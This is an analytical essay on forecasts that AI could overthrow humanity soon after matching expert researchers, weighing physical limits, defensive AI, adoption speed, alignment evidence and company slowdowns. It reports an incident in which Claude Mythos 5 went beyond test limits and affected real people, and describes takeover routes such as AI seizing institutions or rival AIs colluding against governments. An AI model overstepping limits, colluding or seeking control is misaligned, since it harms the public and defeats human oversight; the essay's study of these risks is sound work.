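Even at these optimistic rates, robots and factories would multiply too slowly to support the forecast directly. If they doubled every year, they would take ten years to grow a thousandfold. To be able to overthrow humanity less than a year after matching expert researchers, AI would therefore have to rely mostly on factories, weapons and workers that already exist, or on a much earlier breakthrough in physical technology.

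An overthrow within a year is more plausible than it sounds, because AI could take power without first replacing human workers. Governments and conquerors have usually relied on the labour of the people they rule, and an AI in control of important institutions could do the same until it had robots. So the physical limits are strong evidence against a rapid transformation of the whole economy, but weaker evidence against a rapid loss of political control. They rule out an overthrow within a year only if it would require building a lot of new things.

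### Defenders with AI of their own

An AI trying to seize power would face humans who have AI helping them. Software developers already use AI to find and repair security flaws that other AIs could exploit. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects people to depend on AI in the same way for protection against fraud, propaganda and drones, and eventually for national defence.

This would work best if attackers and defenders had AI of similar quality. The leading companies have been within a few months of each other in recent years, but Cotra points out that the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in ability when progress is fast. At the recent pace given by Davidson and Houlden, software doubles every three months, so a three-month lead amounts to one doubling, which is like having twice as many AI researchers as the nearest rival. If software doubled every eleven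 days, the same lead would amount to about eight doublings, which is like having about 250 times as many.

Cotra thinks the leader's AI might then be too strong for every other AI and every human institution. People would have to rely on that company's AI for protection against that same AI. The company might also keep its best system for its own use. Davidson thought companies would have a reason to, since they might gain more by using AI to build better AI than by selling it.

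Defenders with equally capable AI could still lose if that AI worked against them. Companies will probably use broadly similar methods to train different armies' AIs, and Cotra argues that such training could easily give AIs incentives to undermine human control. Two countries' AIs might then cooperate against both governments, even if their aims differed.

Nobody has shown how large a lead would be decisive. Defenders begin with control of the armies, the electricity supply and the data centres, and they may not need AI as good as the attacker's to keep that control. Rivals might also narrow the gap by copying the leader's discoveries. But the objection that defenders will have strong AI too is much weaker if takeoff takes one year than if it takes ten, so it isn't an independent reason to doubt a forecast of very fast progress.

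Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep its best system to itself. She also suggests requiring them to train AI to obey the law rather than the company. Someone outside the companies would have to check that they complied with either rule.

### Is adoption too slow?

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations change their habits, and it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Electric power took almost forty years to have a clear effect on productivity, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise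 work.

The essay also argues that an AI's power depends on the access and authority people give it, and that companies can withhold both. Even without being sure of an AI's aims, they can monitor it, restrict its permissions and build in ways to shut it down, as engineers do with other dangerous technology. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a system could far surpass humans at AI research and still be unable to overthrow humanity.

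Davidson largely agrees about adoption when AI is aligned. He expects workers and organisations to resist being replaced, and people to be cautious about handing important decisions to a machine even with good evidence that it is safe. But he thinks misaligned AI wouldn't have to wait for people to adopt it, because it could force its way past the restrictions.

AI has already affected people who never chose to use it, though on a small scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models. In 9 of 43 attempts, Mythos 5 went beyond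 the limits of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

The incident shows that AI can have effects outside the company or laboratory that runs it even when adoption is slow. It is much weaker evidence about a takeover, because the institute had removed several of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on and the AI gained no lasting power. The central disagreement is whether such barriers would hold against AI far better at computer security than the people who designed them. Experience with electricity can't settle this, because AI, unlike electricity, could look for ways around regulations.

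### Ability, aims and action

Davidson forecasts only what AI could do. Karnofsky's site, Cold Takes, similarly summarises his argument as a claim that advanced AI could bring down civilisation if, for whatever reason, something pointed it toward that goal.

The probabilities people often give for AI overthrowing humanity are not comparable with Davidson's forecast, because they are personal judgements that combine AI's ability, its aims and the safeguards against it. Davidson wrote in an essay for Planned Obsolescence that thoughtful commentators put the chance that AI will end up overthrowing humanity anywhere from under 5% to over 90%. One of Anthropic's leading researchers put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Someone could accept the less-than-a-year forecast and still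 give a low figure because they think AI will probably be aligned.

There is little good evidence about what AI systems aim for. In the British test, Mythos 5 took the unsanctioned actions while pursuing a task that people had given it, and they don't establish that it wanted power. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to calling such incidents "rogue" because the word attributes human motives to software and obscures more important questions. But an AI can be dangerous without a human-like desire for power. If it ignores limits to finish a task, a much more capable version could do far more damage for the same reason.

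Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to seize control. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

A person could also direct AI to take over. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. Perfectly obedient AI would not take over on its own, but it could make it easier for the person controlling it to do so.

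Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats ability, aims and safeguards separately. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several less severe kinds of misalignment. An argument of this form can still hold if one part is wrong, provided the others are sound.

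In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

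Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Their verdict is good evidence that AI could not overthrow humanity in the summer of 2026, but little evidence about what would happen a year after AI matched expert researchers. Limited capability is the one protection that would disappear under the forecast. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they did, the company would have to rely on the parts of its argument that METR found less convincing.

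### What if companies slow down?

Every version of the forecast assumes that companies use their AI to speed up AI research. Davidson's figure therefore depends on human decisions as well as technology, and it could change by years if companies decided differently.

In Davidson and Houlden's median run, the company makes 4.4 years of progress in the first year because nobody stops to check what the AIs have found. If the company limited itself to twice the recent pace, the same progress would take 2.2 years. The delay from checks would depend heavily on how often they took place. If research stopped for a month each time software had doubled eight times (an ordinary year's progress), the 4.4 years of progress would take about 16 months instead of 12. If it stopped for a month after every doubling, the same progress would take almost four years.

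Slowing down could also make the later stages of an explosion faster. If chip factories keep working during a year-long pause, companies could have about three times as many chips when they resume. Competition is a more immediate problem, because a company with a three-month lead can pause for only about three months before a rival that keeps going catches up. Cotra notes that this puts two kinds of safety in conflict. Closely matched companies are less likely to overpower everyone else, but they have less time to make their AI safe.

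Davidson thought companies would be more likely to hold back if they made specific commitments in advance that outsiders could verify. Anthropic has moved away from one such commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the criticism that the third version of the company's safety policy dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change may be reasonable for a company whose rivals have made no such promise, but it makes a pause harder to predict.

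Cotra reports that after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, partly so they could verify commitments about pace. He said Anthropic would do this whether or not others did. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it gave METR. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies should slow down on their own where necessary, but that lasting safety will probably require shared international standards.

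The length of the interval matters because safety work has to happen within it. Davidson saw a slow transition as a chance to use very capable AI to help solve alignment before much stronger systems arrived. A short interval would leave less time for this, but the same AI workforce could also speed up safety research. If that research went eight times as fast, a year would allow as much work as eight years at today's pace.

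But not all of it would speed up equally. AI can run experiments on other AIs quickly, but people still have to decide whether to trust the results, which may come from the same AIs whose aims are in doubt. Laws and international agreements take even longer. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review in October 2026, about three months after the date its verdict applied to. In the median run, software would have doubled almost ten times in those three months, so the review would have described systems that were out of date by more than a year of normal progress.
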